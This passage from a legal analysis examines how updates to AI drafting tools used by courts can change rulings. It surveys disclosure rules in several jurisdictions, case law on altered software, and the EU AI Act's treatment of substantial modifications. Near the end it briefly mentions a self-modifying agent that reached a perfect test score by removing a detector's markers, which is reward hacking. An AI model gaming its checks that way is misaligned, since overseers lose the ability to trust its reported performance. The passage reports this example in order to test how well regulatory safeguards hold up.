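This gives a *c* of about 0.056, or 56 motions. The update has a real effect, but the count of 140 overstates it.

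The calculation assumes that every motion is equally unstable, which is unlikely. If 900 motions always get the same answer and the other 100 are equally likely to get either answer, the minority answer still appears in 5% of runs overall, but two runs disagree on only 50 motions instead of 95. A court should therefore run the old version twice on its own test cases and count the disagreements, then do the same with the new version, because an update can make a tool more or less stable. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed answers on 14 of the 50 questions (28%) that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested it on, probably a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though o1's temperature was fixed at 1.

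Noise may also account for part of the 21% disagreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. GPT-4o's answers varied between runs on 215 of the 500 questions. If 19 of its 20 runs had given the same answer on each of those 215, two runs would disagree on about 4% of all 500 questions. If the runs had split 10 to 10 on each, two runs would disagree on 21.5%. On many of the 215 questions, nearly all the runs agreed, so the true figure is probably well below 21.5%, and at least some of the disagreement between the two models is likely to be real.

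The party that lost the summary judgment motion in December would learn little from a single draft by each version, but much more from twenty. If the June version denied the motion 19 times and the December version granted it 18 times, the update almost certainly changed the tool's usual answer. If both versions granted it about half the time, the party lost largely by chance. Either result would be useful on appeal, but the party can get it only while someone can still run the June version.

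### From a changed draft to a changed ruling

In court, a human judge decides whether to accept the AI system's draft, but no human did so in the AI-judge experiments. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a study in which a judge went against a risk assessment tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. The human decisions were about equally accurate with and without the tool. If a judge would have rejected the old version's draft but accepts the new version's, the ruling may be the same with either version.

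We can't infer from that study how often a judge would reject a draft ruling, because a draft contains pages of reasons and may be harder to set aside than a risk score. If drafts anchor judges, as critics of the Los Angeles pilot fear, most of the 140 changes could reach the final order.

A large trial in Pakistan came closer to ordinary court work. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received an assistant built on GPT-4 and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general seminar on technology and law, and the third received only the seminar. Access to the assistant without the training had little effect. Trained judges used the assistant four times as much as judges who had it but attended only the seminar, and districts with more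 trained judges resolved more cases. The rate of appeals fell slightly.

The Pakistani trial compared judges who had a tool with judges who did not, so it did not measure how updating a tool affects rulings. To measure that, a court would have to assign incoming motions at random to the old or new version and compare the judges' final orders. Without that comparison, tests of models can show that drafts would change, but not how many litigants would win or lose as a result.

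The legal setting also affects how many outcomes a new version changes. The AI-judge experiments gave models short, complete problems, while a trial judge may have incomplete papers, a lawyer who abandons an argument at the hearing, and an appellate court that can reverse the decision. Whatever a court's tool adds to its underlying model could also raise or lower the number of changed outcomes.

### What a judge no longer knows

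The training in Pakistan covered which tasks suited the assistant, where it fell short and how to check its output. Judges who use any tool for long enough learn similar lessons, but those lessons are about the version they used. When the version changes, expert users cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea beyond the model to changes in data, thresholds, interfaces and human oversight.

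Suppose a judge has noticed that a tool often mishandles expert evidence but is reliable on deadlines, so she rereads every expert report herself and accepts the tool's account of deadlines. Suppose also that, in the example of 1,000 motions, the 100 cases that only the new version gets right all involve expert evidence, and the 40 that only the old version got right all involve deadlines.

Under the old version she catches the 100 errors about expert evidence and misses the other 100, so 900 of her rulings are right. After the update she still rereads the expert reports, where the tool no longer makes those 100 errors. She misses the other 100 errors as before, along with 40 new ones about deadlines, so 860 of her rulings are right. The tool's accuracy has risen from 80% to 86%, while hers has fallen from 90% to 86%.

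Telling the judge about the update may not be enough. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways a user can be left without a usable explanation. The provider may never have recorded what changed. The record may be somewhere the user cannot get at it, such as another department's files. Or the user may have the record but find it too technical, or too long to read in the time available. If a notice said only that the vendor had "improved retrieval performance", this judge would not know that she needed to start checking deadlines again.

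She could ask the new version to explain its draft, but that would give her reasons for the new answer, not for why it differs from the old one. Posner warned in his lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons an AI system gives are what led to its decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert had also found sound legal analysis on both sides of the same question, so comparing the two drafts might show her where they differ but not why.

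One remedy Hatherley proposes is update compatibility, which means limiting updates so that a system keeps behaving as before where continuity matters. For the judge in this example, the provider could hold back the new version until it handled deadlines as reliably as the old one, even though its overall score was already higher. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a general halt to updates, because a system that never changes gradually stops fitting the conditions in which people use it.

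Two copies of the same product can also behave differently on the same day if their settings or update schedules differ. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside are both testing Learned Hand, so a lawyer who files the same motion in both could face two different AI-written analyses. A judge who moved from one court to the other might keep habits that suited only the first court's version.

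## What courts must disclose now

A litigant who suspects that an update affected a ruling needs to know whether the court used AI, which version it used, and whether that version changed while the case was pending. For the December ruling in the summary judgment example, the court could disclose its use of AI in a single line stating that a named tool had written a first draft. To disclose the version, it would add the release date, the underlying model and the date of the instructions. To disclose the change, it would tell both sides that the company had replaced part of the software in September, between the two drafts. Most current court rules deal only with whether AI was used, and they differ on whether the parties need to know about that use.

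### Telling the parties about AI use

A judge in England and Wales can use AI on a case without disclosing it. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They must read the underlying documents themselves, check any AI output and take personal responsibility for what they issue. This treats AI as preparation, like a judicial assistant's memo, and a party who dislikes the result can still appeal against the judge's reasons. An appeal offers less protection if an AI draft anchored the judge, who may then have written reasons to support a conclusion that came from the tool.

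The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the rule that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Rose also reports that the judiciary says transparency helps support its approach, but mentions no duty to tell the parties in a case that the judge used AI.

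Expert witnesses in the same courts may soon have to disclose more than judges do. On 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published its final report on AI in court documents. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), the council recommends that experts declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, with enough information to allow scrutiny. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that the court and the opposing party must be able to test the evidence. The council rejected general declarations for other court documents, and judges' own use of AI was outside its remit.

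Under that proposal, an engineer who used AI to write two paragraphs on why a wall cracked would have to declare it, but a judge who used AI to summarise the engineer's report would not. One argument for this difference is that a judge gives reasons and is not a witness whom the parties can cross-examine. But a summary that left out the engineer's main reservation could mislead the judge as badly as a flawed expert report.

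Judge Sarah Smith, whose Illinois standing order rules out delegating decisions to AI, has chosen to disclose more than English judges must. The National Law Review reports that her August 2026 addendum describes how her court uses AI, for example to edit and summarise, and that she mainly uses Westlaw CoCounsel, a legal research assistant. She already required lawyers to tell opposing counsel about some of their AI use, and thought it unfair not to meet the same standard herself. Because the addendum covers her practice in general, a party can learn from it that she may have used AI, but not whether she used it on that party's motion.

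The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* compares rules for judges in several jurisdictions. Colombia requires court staff to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tools they used and how. California asks judges to consider disclosure when they use generative AI to create content for the public, and New Zealand does not require disclosure. Two entries are doubtful. The commission lists Canada as requiring disclosure, but the text it quotes is a Canadian court's promise not to use AI in its judgments without first consulting the public. It lists Illinois as not requiring disclosure, but the policy it quotes concerns "a pleading", which is a document filed by a party, so the quoted text does not settle what an Illinois judge should disclose about a ruling.

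The commission also found that no court in Victoria had issued AI guidance to its judges. The state's Supreme Court has since done so, as Carolino (2026) reports in *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. US federal rulemaking on AI has been slower. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the project, partly because they cannot agree on how to define AI.

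The Philippine Supreme Court requires an unusually detailed notice under a framework it adopted in February 2026. The notice must identify the tool, its purpose, the extent of its use and the degree of human oversight, and must state that the user kept the output, according to Daily Tribune's *May AI decide a court case?* (2026). The full court must also approve each tool before anyone uses it, as Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026) reports. Keeping the output would help in the summary judgment example, because a party who obtained the December draft could see what the judge changed before signing the order. However, a duty to keep the draft does not by itself require anyone to show it to the parties.

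Brazil aims to make the public generally aware of AI use in courts, but keeps the details of individual cases in internal records. Under Article 1 of the National Council of Justice's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, indicators and plain-language public reports should make people aware of AI use where applicable. Moreira Junior, in *Transparência qualificada e uso ético da inteligência artificial no Judiciário*, explains that courts must record AI use in an internal register, which parties and others with a legitimate interest can ask to see. He defends this as proportionate, but a party who does not suspect AI use has no reason to ask.

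Two international bodies favour telling the parties more. In a 2023 survey cited in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), 44% of people working in justice systems used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. Under the revised draft of May 2025, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes, judges should disclose generative AI used to draft rulings and mark the AI's text with quotation marks and a citation. UNESCO issued the final guidelines in December 2025, with 15 principles and an emphasis on human oversight and auditability, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). Quotation marks can identify AI text that appears in a ruling, but not an AI summary that shaped the judge's view of the facts without any of its wording being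 used.

The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), recommend that all parties have equal access to AI outputs and to information about AI use in their proceedings. In a court that followed this advice, both sides could read the draft as well as the summary, unlike parties who use the AI Arbitrator.

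### Disclosing the version and its changes

If the company behind CoCounsel replaced the underlying model, Judge Smith's description of her practice could still be accurate, and so could a Philippine notice that names the tool and its purpose.

| Rule or guidance | Use | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 | Generally not required | Silent | Silent |
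| Judge Smith's addendum, August 2026 | General description of her practice | None reported | None reported |
| UNESCO, revised draft of May 2025 | Required for text drafted with AI | Citation required, but no version specified in the quoted passage | Not covered in the quoted passage |
| Philippines, framework of February 2026 | Required, with purpose and extent | Tool named; no version reported | None reported |
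| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Public awareness, plus an internal register | A model registry exists | Internal check at each update |
| Council of Europe guidelines, December 2025 | Transparency and equal access | Detailed logs recommended | Rollback plans for advanced uses |

The English guidance requires judges to understand a tool's basic capabilities and limits before they use it. It does not mention versions or updates, so nothing in it prompts judges to revise that understanding when the tool changes.

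Under the 2026 position statement, judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled, which removes one way for answers to change from day to day. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a central steering group assesses legal, ethical and security issues before new products or uses can proceed. A new model inside an approved product might not count as either. The New Law Journal reports that judges have a version of Microsoft Copilot and a system developed in-house by the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. The government should find it easier to control updates to the in-house system than to Copilot.

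Brazil's resolution deals with change more directly, because Article 5 requires courts to check a system's compatibility with fundamental rights at every stage of its life, including updates and any retraining. The article does not require courts to tell the parties about an update. If there are signs of a rights violation, however, the bar association and public prosecutors can see the system's impact assessments and ask a national committee to consider an audit.

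The resolution also provides for Sinapses, a platform on which courts can store, test and audit AI models. If courts kept it up to date, it could help establish which model a court was using on a given day. At a November 2025 meeting, CNJ's AI committee noted that few courts were using Sinapses and discussed having courts list their AI systems online, with each system's purpose and stage of implementation (CNJ, 2025). That list would disclose which systems courts use, but it might not reveal when a system changes, because a product could go through several versions at the same stage.

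The risk list printed with CNJ's *Resolução nº 616, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classes text that helps a judge prepare a ruling as low-risk if the judge supervises the work and produces the final version. Article 11 of Resolution 615 requires regular audits only for high-risk systems, so a drafting tool in Brazil may also be exempt from them. Article 8 still calls for continuous validation of AI that supports judicial decisions, so an update to a low-risk tool should get some checking.

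The Council of Europe guidelines recommend "full traceability", which they describe in terms of detailed logs of inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions. If those logs also recorded the software version, someone could later identify which version wrote a draft. The guidelines also call for protocols for returning to an earlier version (rollback) before courts adopt advanced functions such as proposed drafts. Rollback is possible only if the supplier has not retired the earlier version.

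The guidelines' list of terms for contracts with AI companies does not include a duty to warn the court before a model changes, though it does include security audits, liability for failures and a ban on using judicial data for retraining without permission. This omission matters for the products courts use. Of 33 respondents to CEPEJ's October 2025 survey, 46% confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and 74% of those reported standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT.

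An update can also turn a permitted use of a tool into a prohibited one. The Gujarat High Court in India prohibits AI for drafting orders or sentencing but permits it for research and "support in drafting", according to *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald. Suppose a permitted tool polishes a judge's wording, and a new version begins to supply missing steps in her reasoning. The judge might then be using AI for a prohibited purpose without having changed anything she does. The article proposes that court committees oversee each tool, from choosing its task to monitoring its performance, which could catch such a change.

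### Court decisions on changed software

Court policies are recent, but judges have dealt with altered or unexamined software for years. The leading decisions concern tools used by agencies, laboratories and police forces, and one risk score that a judge considered at sentencing. None concerns an update to a court's own drafting tool.

The decision that comes closest to imposing a duty to announce a change concerned home care. Arkansas pays for carers to help people with severe disabilities bathe, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. In 2016 the Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their assessments, and the group largely determined the hours. Some people lost much of their care and argued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) that the department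 had not given the public proper notice of the new method. The Supreme Court of Arkansas accepted that these people were likely to succeed and upheld a temporary restraining order against the department.

The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was less accurate than the nurses, because their argument was about notice. But the order was provisional, and the department had replaced human judgement with an algorithm, a bigger step than updating an existing one. The notice requirement also came from a law on rulemaking by state agencies. Such laws generally exclude courts, so a litigant in Los Angeles probably could not use one to challenge an update to Learned Hand.

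New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a particular person, and a state commission approved it in 2010. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal prosecution in Manhattan, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the medical examiner's laboratory to give the defence the source code. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations. The laboratory had added that function after the commission approved the program, so the approval did not cover it.

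New York's highest court considered the same tool in *People v. Williams* (2020). It held that the trial judge should not have admitted the results without a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. The commission's approval could not replace scrutiny by independent scientists, especially since the laboratory had built the program and controlled access to it. The court based its decision on that lack of scrutiny, not on the later alteration, so the case does not establish that every change to approved software requires a new hearing.

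In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey examined version NJ 3.11 of the firmware (built-in software) in the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device. After independent experts had studied the source code, the court allowed prosecutors to use the test results, subject to conditions. It also found a programming error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third breath sample, and ordered a correction. Because the decision identified the firmware version, a driver tested later could ask whether the device had run the same one.

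A breath-testing device is easier to check than a drafting tool. A technician can test the device on a sample with a known alcohol content before and after an update and compare the readings. A summary judgment motion often has no agreed answer to compare a draft against. A court could still approve a numbered version of a drafting tool, as is done with breath-testing devices, without deciding what the correct draft would be.

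*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the closest case to one about a judge's own use of AI. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The sentencing judge considered a COMPAS score that rated him a high risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not test the score's accuracy because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal history used to produce the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court also held that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

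The court also required written warnings in any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. One warning states that such tools need constant monitoring and "re-norming" as populations change. Re-norming updates the norm group, which is the set of people against whom a tool ranks each defendant. Suppose a defendant's answers put her above 72% of the old norm group but only 64% of a new one. On COMPAS's ten-band scale, she would move from the eighth band, which is high risk, to the seventh, which is medium risk, although nothing about her had changed.

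The *Loomis* warning would alert a judge that a score could be out of date, but it does not require anyone to disclose when the company last re-normed the tool, which version produced the score or what the score would have been under the previous norms. The court said the warnings should change as new information appears. They are mainly for the judge who receives the report, so they work as advice on how much weight to give a score, not as notice that the tool has changed.

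### Trade secrets and explanations

A provider may refuse to describe a change because it considers the details a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that defence in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people subject to certain automated decisions are entitled to under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

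The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company might usefully explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much she could see.

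The words "actually applied" matter for software that changes. If the company had replaced its scoring model since the decision, an explanation of the new model would not describe how the decision about her was made. The company would seem to need a record of the old model, although the court did not rule on version records or on any duty to announce updates.

The judgment gives little direct help to someone whose judge used a drafting tool. The right to this explanation belongs to people affected by decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes cases where the judge seriously reviews the draft but may not exclude those where the judge simply signs it. The court's way of handling secrecy could still be useful in other cases, where a judge could examine a provider's change log privately and release only the relevant entries.

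### An arbitrator's continuing duty

Arbitrators must already keep disclosing facts as a case proceeds, but for a different purpose. Article 12 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations text on which many countries base their arbitration statutes, requires arbitrators to disclose circumstances likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence. The duty runs from appointment to the end of the proceedings. The American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI Arbitrator impose a similar duty on the human arbitrator.

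Suppose the association replaces the model that drafts awards while a dispute between a builder and a property owner is pending. The replacement may change the draft, but it creates no relationship between the arbitrator and either side, so on an ordinary reading the continuing duty does not cover it. The arbitrator would not have to disclose the replacement even if she knew the new model interpreted delay clauses differently.

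Some changes could fall within the duty. If a data centre's owner and builder were in dispute, and the association switched to a model supplied by the owner, the builder would have reason to worry about the draft. Even then, the wording would fit imperfectly, because the association, not the arbitrator, would have the commercial relationship with the owner. An arbitrator with a financial stake in the owner would be a clearer case, but she would have to disclose that stake whatever software she used, because the owner was a party.

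The parties' consent may be a better basis for objecting than impartiality. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. A builder could argue that he had agreed to a preliminary decision by the system that existed when he filed, not by its replacement. The argument looks weak under the association's current rules, which do not guarantee a fixed version. It would be stronger if the arbitration agreement specified a version and required both sides' consent to any change.

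### Remedies

An appeal is the usual remedy for a wrong ruling, but an appellate court may leave the result in place even when it finds a mistake in how the lower court reached it. In *People v. Williams*, New York's highest court found that the trial judge should have held a hearing but upheld the conviction because the error was harmless. The party that lost the summary judgment motion could face the same obstacle, because an appellate court that reviews the papers for itself and agrees with the ruling has little reason to consider which version of the AI system drafted it.

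A stronger appeal would involve a decision where the judge had some discretion, such as whether to allow late evidence. If the old version usually recommended admitting it and the new one usually recommended excluding it, the update might have influenced a choice that an appellate court would otherwise respect. The party would have to test both versions to show this.

*Ledgerwood* offers a different remedy because the defect was the missing notice, not a wrong result. A court could treat an undisclosed change the same way and reconsider the motion without the tool, but only if a rule required disclosure. The English guidance does not require it, so a party there cannot complain that the judge broke the guidance by failing to mention an update.

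Litigants may also struggle to get the information. American courts generally refuse to let litigants question judges about how they reached their decisions, a principle the US Supreme Court endorsed in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). But a vendor's release notes record what happened to a product and reveal nothing about a judge's thinking, so a party could argue for access to them. The court could protect confidential material with an order like the one that initially restricted access to the DNA program's code in *Johnson*.

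Suing the judge is unlikely to work in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, the Nevada case about a ruling allegedly left to AI, the plaintiff argued against immunity on the grounds that a fully delegated ruling was not a judge's act and that the delegation put it outside the judge's jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware reports that the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking, among other things, whether it is a normal part of a judge's job and whether it concerned a case before that judge. A ruling in a pending case met that test, however the judge was alleged to have produced it.

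If immunity covers a judge who allegedly used no human judgement, it should also cover one who did not disclose a software update. The ruling does not make either practice lawful, and it does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court. The claim was against a judge, so the ruling does not settle whether a litigant could sue the vendor. A vendor might argue that it owed its duties to the court that bought the tool and that the judge's independent decision caused any loss.

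Other remedies apply to the court or the state rather than the individual judge. Under Article 8 of Brazil's Resolution 615, a court that finds discriminatory bias in an AI system must correct it, and may have to suspend or withdraw the system. This protects later litigants but does not by itself reopen an earlier case. The Council of Europe guidelines recommend that the state remain liable for damage caused by generative AI in the justice system. A litigant harmed by a faulty update could then claim against the state even if the judge were immune, but would still have to prove that the update, rather than chance or the merits of the case, caused the loss.

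## How the EU AI Act treats changes after deployment

Brazil's courts must check an AI system whenever someone updates it. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI as a product, will put a comparable duty on the company that supplies the system. Before selling a system in a "high-risk" category, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as those on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is broadly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose.

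These duties will apply to court tools from 2 December 2027. Until then no regulator can enforce them against the supplier of a drafting tool, so any account of how they will apply to a particular update is a prediction.

### Which tools are high-risk

Point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar systems in arbitration and other alternatives to court. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply point 8(a) to common tools.

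| What the tool does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, or the reasoning in them | High-risk |
| Drafts payment orders or small-claims decisions from templates | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not covered |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not covered |
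| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Polishes the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it does not address | Exempt |

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) for comment on 19 May 2026. According to the introductory part, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's reading of point 8(a) could end up before the Court. The point joins researching the law "and" applying it, but the Commission treats either as enough to make a tool high-risk. The vendor of a tool that only interprets case law could argue that a tool must do both.

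A European court with a tool like Learned Hand would be using a high-risk system even if its judges reviewed and rewrote every draft. In the European Commission's view, classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and human review does not change that purpose. According to Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital helps to interpret the binding articles and does not create a prohibition of its own. The binding rule is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

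The exemptions in the table come from Article 6(3). A provider can claim one if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. The Commission reads these grounds narrowly. A tool that recommends a result in a particular case does not count as preparatory work, and a harmless module loses its exemption if it feeds a larger system that influences decisions. A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their behaviour from personal data, never qualifies.

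The entry for chronologies is the hardest to defend, because choosing which events belong in a timeline involves some evaluation. The Commission reasons that a tool that builds chronologies organises material without evaluating it, but in the age discrimination example, a timeline could leave out the manager's remark about "younger energy". If the final guidelines keep this entry, none of the rules on high-risk systems would apply to an update that changed what the tool left out.

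Point 8(a) covers arbitration because awards bind the parties, but not mediation, which usually ends in a voluntary agreement. The AI Arbitrator drafts awards, so it would be high-risk if the Act applied to it. The Act covers providers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. It is unclear whether a builder who enforced an American award against assets in Spain would be using the system's output in the EU.

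An update can also move a tool into the high-risk category. If a search engine for case law starts suggesting how each precedent applies to the judge's case, the vendor would have to treat it as a high-risk system from then on, because there is no earlier conformity assessment to compare the change with. If a court configured a general chatbot to draft judgments, Article 25 would make the court the provider, with a provider's duties. CERRE finds it less clear whether the court becomes the provider when staff just start using a general assistant for such work. The chatbot company would have to help the court comply unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

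### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. In the wording that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the definition combines three conditions:

substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose altered)

A change counts as planned if the provider foresaw it in the initial conformity assessment. The provider therefore decides how much to plan for, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment will be necessary later. A statement such as "we will replace the underlying model from time to time" would give an assessor nothing to assess. The provider would have a much stronger case that the change was planned if its file set out the tests each new model must pass and the results that would block its release.

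The condition on compliance is harder to apply, partly because the Act describes it in two ways. Article 3(23) requires that the change has affected compliance. The preamble's wider version, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, requires only that a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If the two conflict, the article should prevail.

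Even the article does not specify whether a change affects compliance only when the system stops meeting a requirement, or also when it meets the requirement to a different degree. In the earlier example of 1,000 motions, an update raised a tool's accuracy from 80% to 86% and changed 140 outcomes. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. On the narrow reading, the new version still complies, so the update is not substantial, but on the wider reading, the declared figure is out of date and the update has affected compliance.

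Neither reading deals well with the update that got 70 more cases right but 70 others newly wrong, because the declared accuracy of 80% remains correct. Article 15 also requires a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be consistent throughout its life, but it does not require two versions to decide the same case in the same way. A regulator might still find that the update had made the tool less accurate for one group of litigants, but only by checking accuracy for that group separately.

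The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor that began marketing a civil drafting tool for sentencing would probably change that purpose, although both uses fall under point 8(a). CERRE considers a move from one listed use to another a fairly clear change, but an expansion within a single listed use ambiguous.

Responsibility for the new assessment depends on who made the change, and usually falls on the vendor. Under Article 25, a court that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, and the original vendor must give it the necessary information and reasonable technical access. A court whose IT department rewrites a tool's instructions could therefore take on duties it had not planned for. The new assessment may not require repeating every test, since CERRE cites general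 EU product guidance that exempts aspects the change did not affect.

### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after a provider has sold them or put them into service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed these changes, and describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

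The exception for pre-determined changes is more sensibly read as letting the provider set limits on what the system may change than as requiring it to know each change in advance. No person chooses the particular changes in self-modification, and a system whose every change is already known isn't learning anything, so the stricter reading would make the exception useless. CERRE similarly says that performance changes resulting from user feedback can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

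Some self-modification could meet this standard. A provider might let a drafting tool save notes about a judge's preferred headings and paragraph length, block notes about legal content, and test the tool every night against a fixed set of motions. An assessor could examine those limits before any judge used the tool. A saved note that a judge does not want damages discussed would break the limits, because it concerns the draft's legal content.

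The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, is much harder to fit in. A provider could write in its file that the system may change any part of its code as long as its test score does not fall. That sets a goal and a test, but an assessor still would not know what functions the system might acquire or what risks they would bring. The test also would not always catch a bad change. The agent that got a perfect score by removing a detector's markers, for example, would have complied with the plan.

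Adding tests until the remaining risk is small could work for a tool that extracts dates from documents, because a date is either right or wrong. But summary judgment drafts often have no agreed answer, and a set of tests can't cover every way a system might learn to reason differently. If a person had to approve each change, the changes would be ordinary vendor updates. Treating open-ended self-modification as pre-determined would therefore seem to deprive the requirement to assess changes in advance of most of its meaning. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this point.

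### Three changes to a drafting tool

Suppose a court in Vienna uses a tool that drafts rulings on civil motions. The vendor's assessment of the tool under the Act includes a plan to retrain it every three months on newly published appellate decisions. Each new version must decide at least 80% of a set of test motions correctly, and its accuracy may fall by no more than two percentage points in any area of law.

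The September retraining raises overall accuracy to 86% and lowers accuracy in employment cases by one point. Because this change is within the plan, it is not a substantial modification, even if it reverses the result for some employees. If employment accuracy had fallen by five points, the change would have been outside the plan and would probably have affected compliance. The exception for learning systems is not really needed here, because the vendor retrained the tool and Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes of any kind, not just those a tool makes by itself.

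Now suppose the vendor replaces the underlying model in September, but its plan covers only retraining. The tool's purpose is the same, so whether the change is substantial depends on whether it affects the tool's compliance with the Act. A new model can affect accuracy, robustness and the kind of mistakes the tool makes, and the technical documentation would describe a model the court no longer uses. A replacement that changed half the outcomes, as moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could have done in Posner and Saran's experiment, should count as substantial, while one that left test results almost unchanged might not.

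It is less obvious who is responsible when the vendor requests the model by an alias and the model company puts a new model behind it. Article 25 extends a provider's duties to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. Read literally, this could make the model company the provider of every court tool that uses the alias, including tools it does not know about. Holding the vendor responsible is more plausible, because it chose an alias over a fixed snapshot. The Act also requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. This agreement could include advance warning of a new model.

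Finally, suppose the tool writes a small program to extract dates from witness statements and saves it for later cases. If the vendor's plan allowed the tool to improve how it extracts dates, and the program passed the required tests, the exception for learning systems could apply. But a program that estimated a claimant's chances on appeal would give the tool a new function, whereas the recital refers to adapting how existing functions are carried out.

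The condition on intended purpose would probably not apply to that program, because the provider specifies the intended purpose. A tool can start doing something new while its instructions and sales material stay the same. CERRE identifies a related problem with agents, whose effective purpose may emerge from their behaviour without anyone deciding to use them for it. A regulator would therefore have to show that the program affected compliance, for example because judges could not oversee estimates they had not been told about.

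The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) does not depend on who or what made the change, so a system can substantially modify itself. When it does, no deployer or third party has taken over the vendor's obligations under Article 25, so the vendor should remain responsible. In practice, it is hard for the vendor to find out about the change, especially if the court runs its own installation.

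### Who learns that a system has changed

The Act creates several records that could reveal a change, but most of them go to the vendor, the court or a regulator.

| Provision | Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Version, planned changes and relevant changes made by the provider | Regulators |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Accuracy, planned changes, maintenance and software updates | The court, and the public through the EU database |
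| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Events that may indicate a risk or a substantial modification | The vendor and the court |
| EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | Entries for the system and for the court's use of it | The public |
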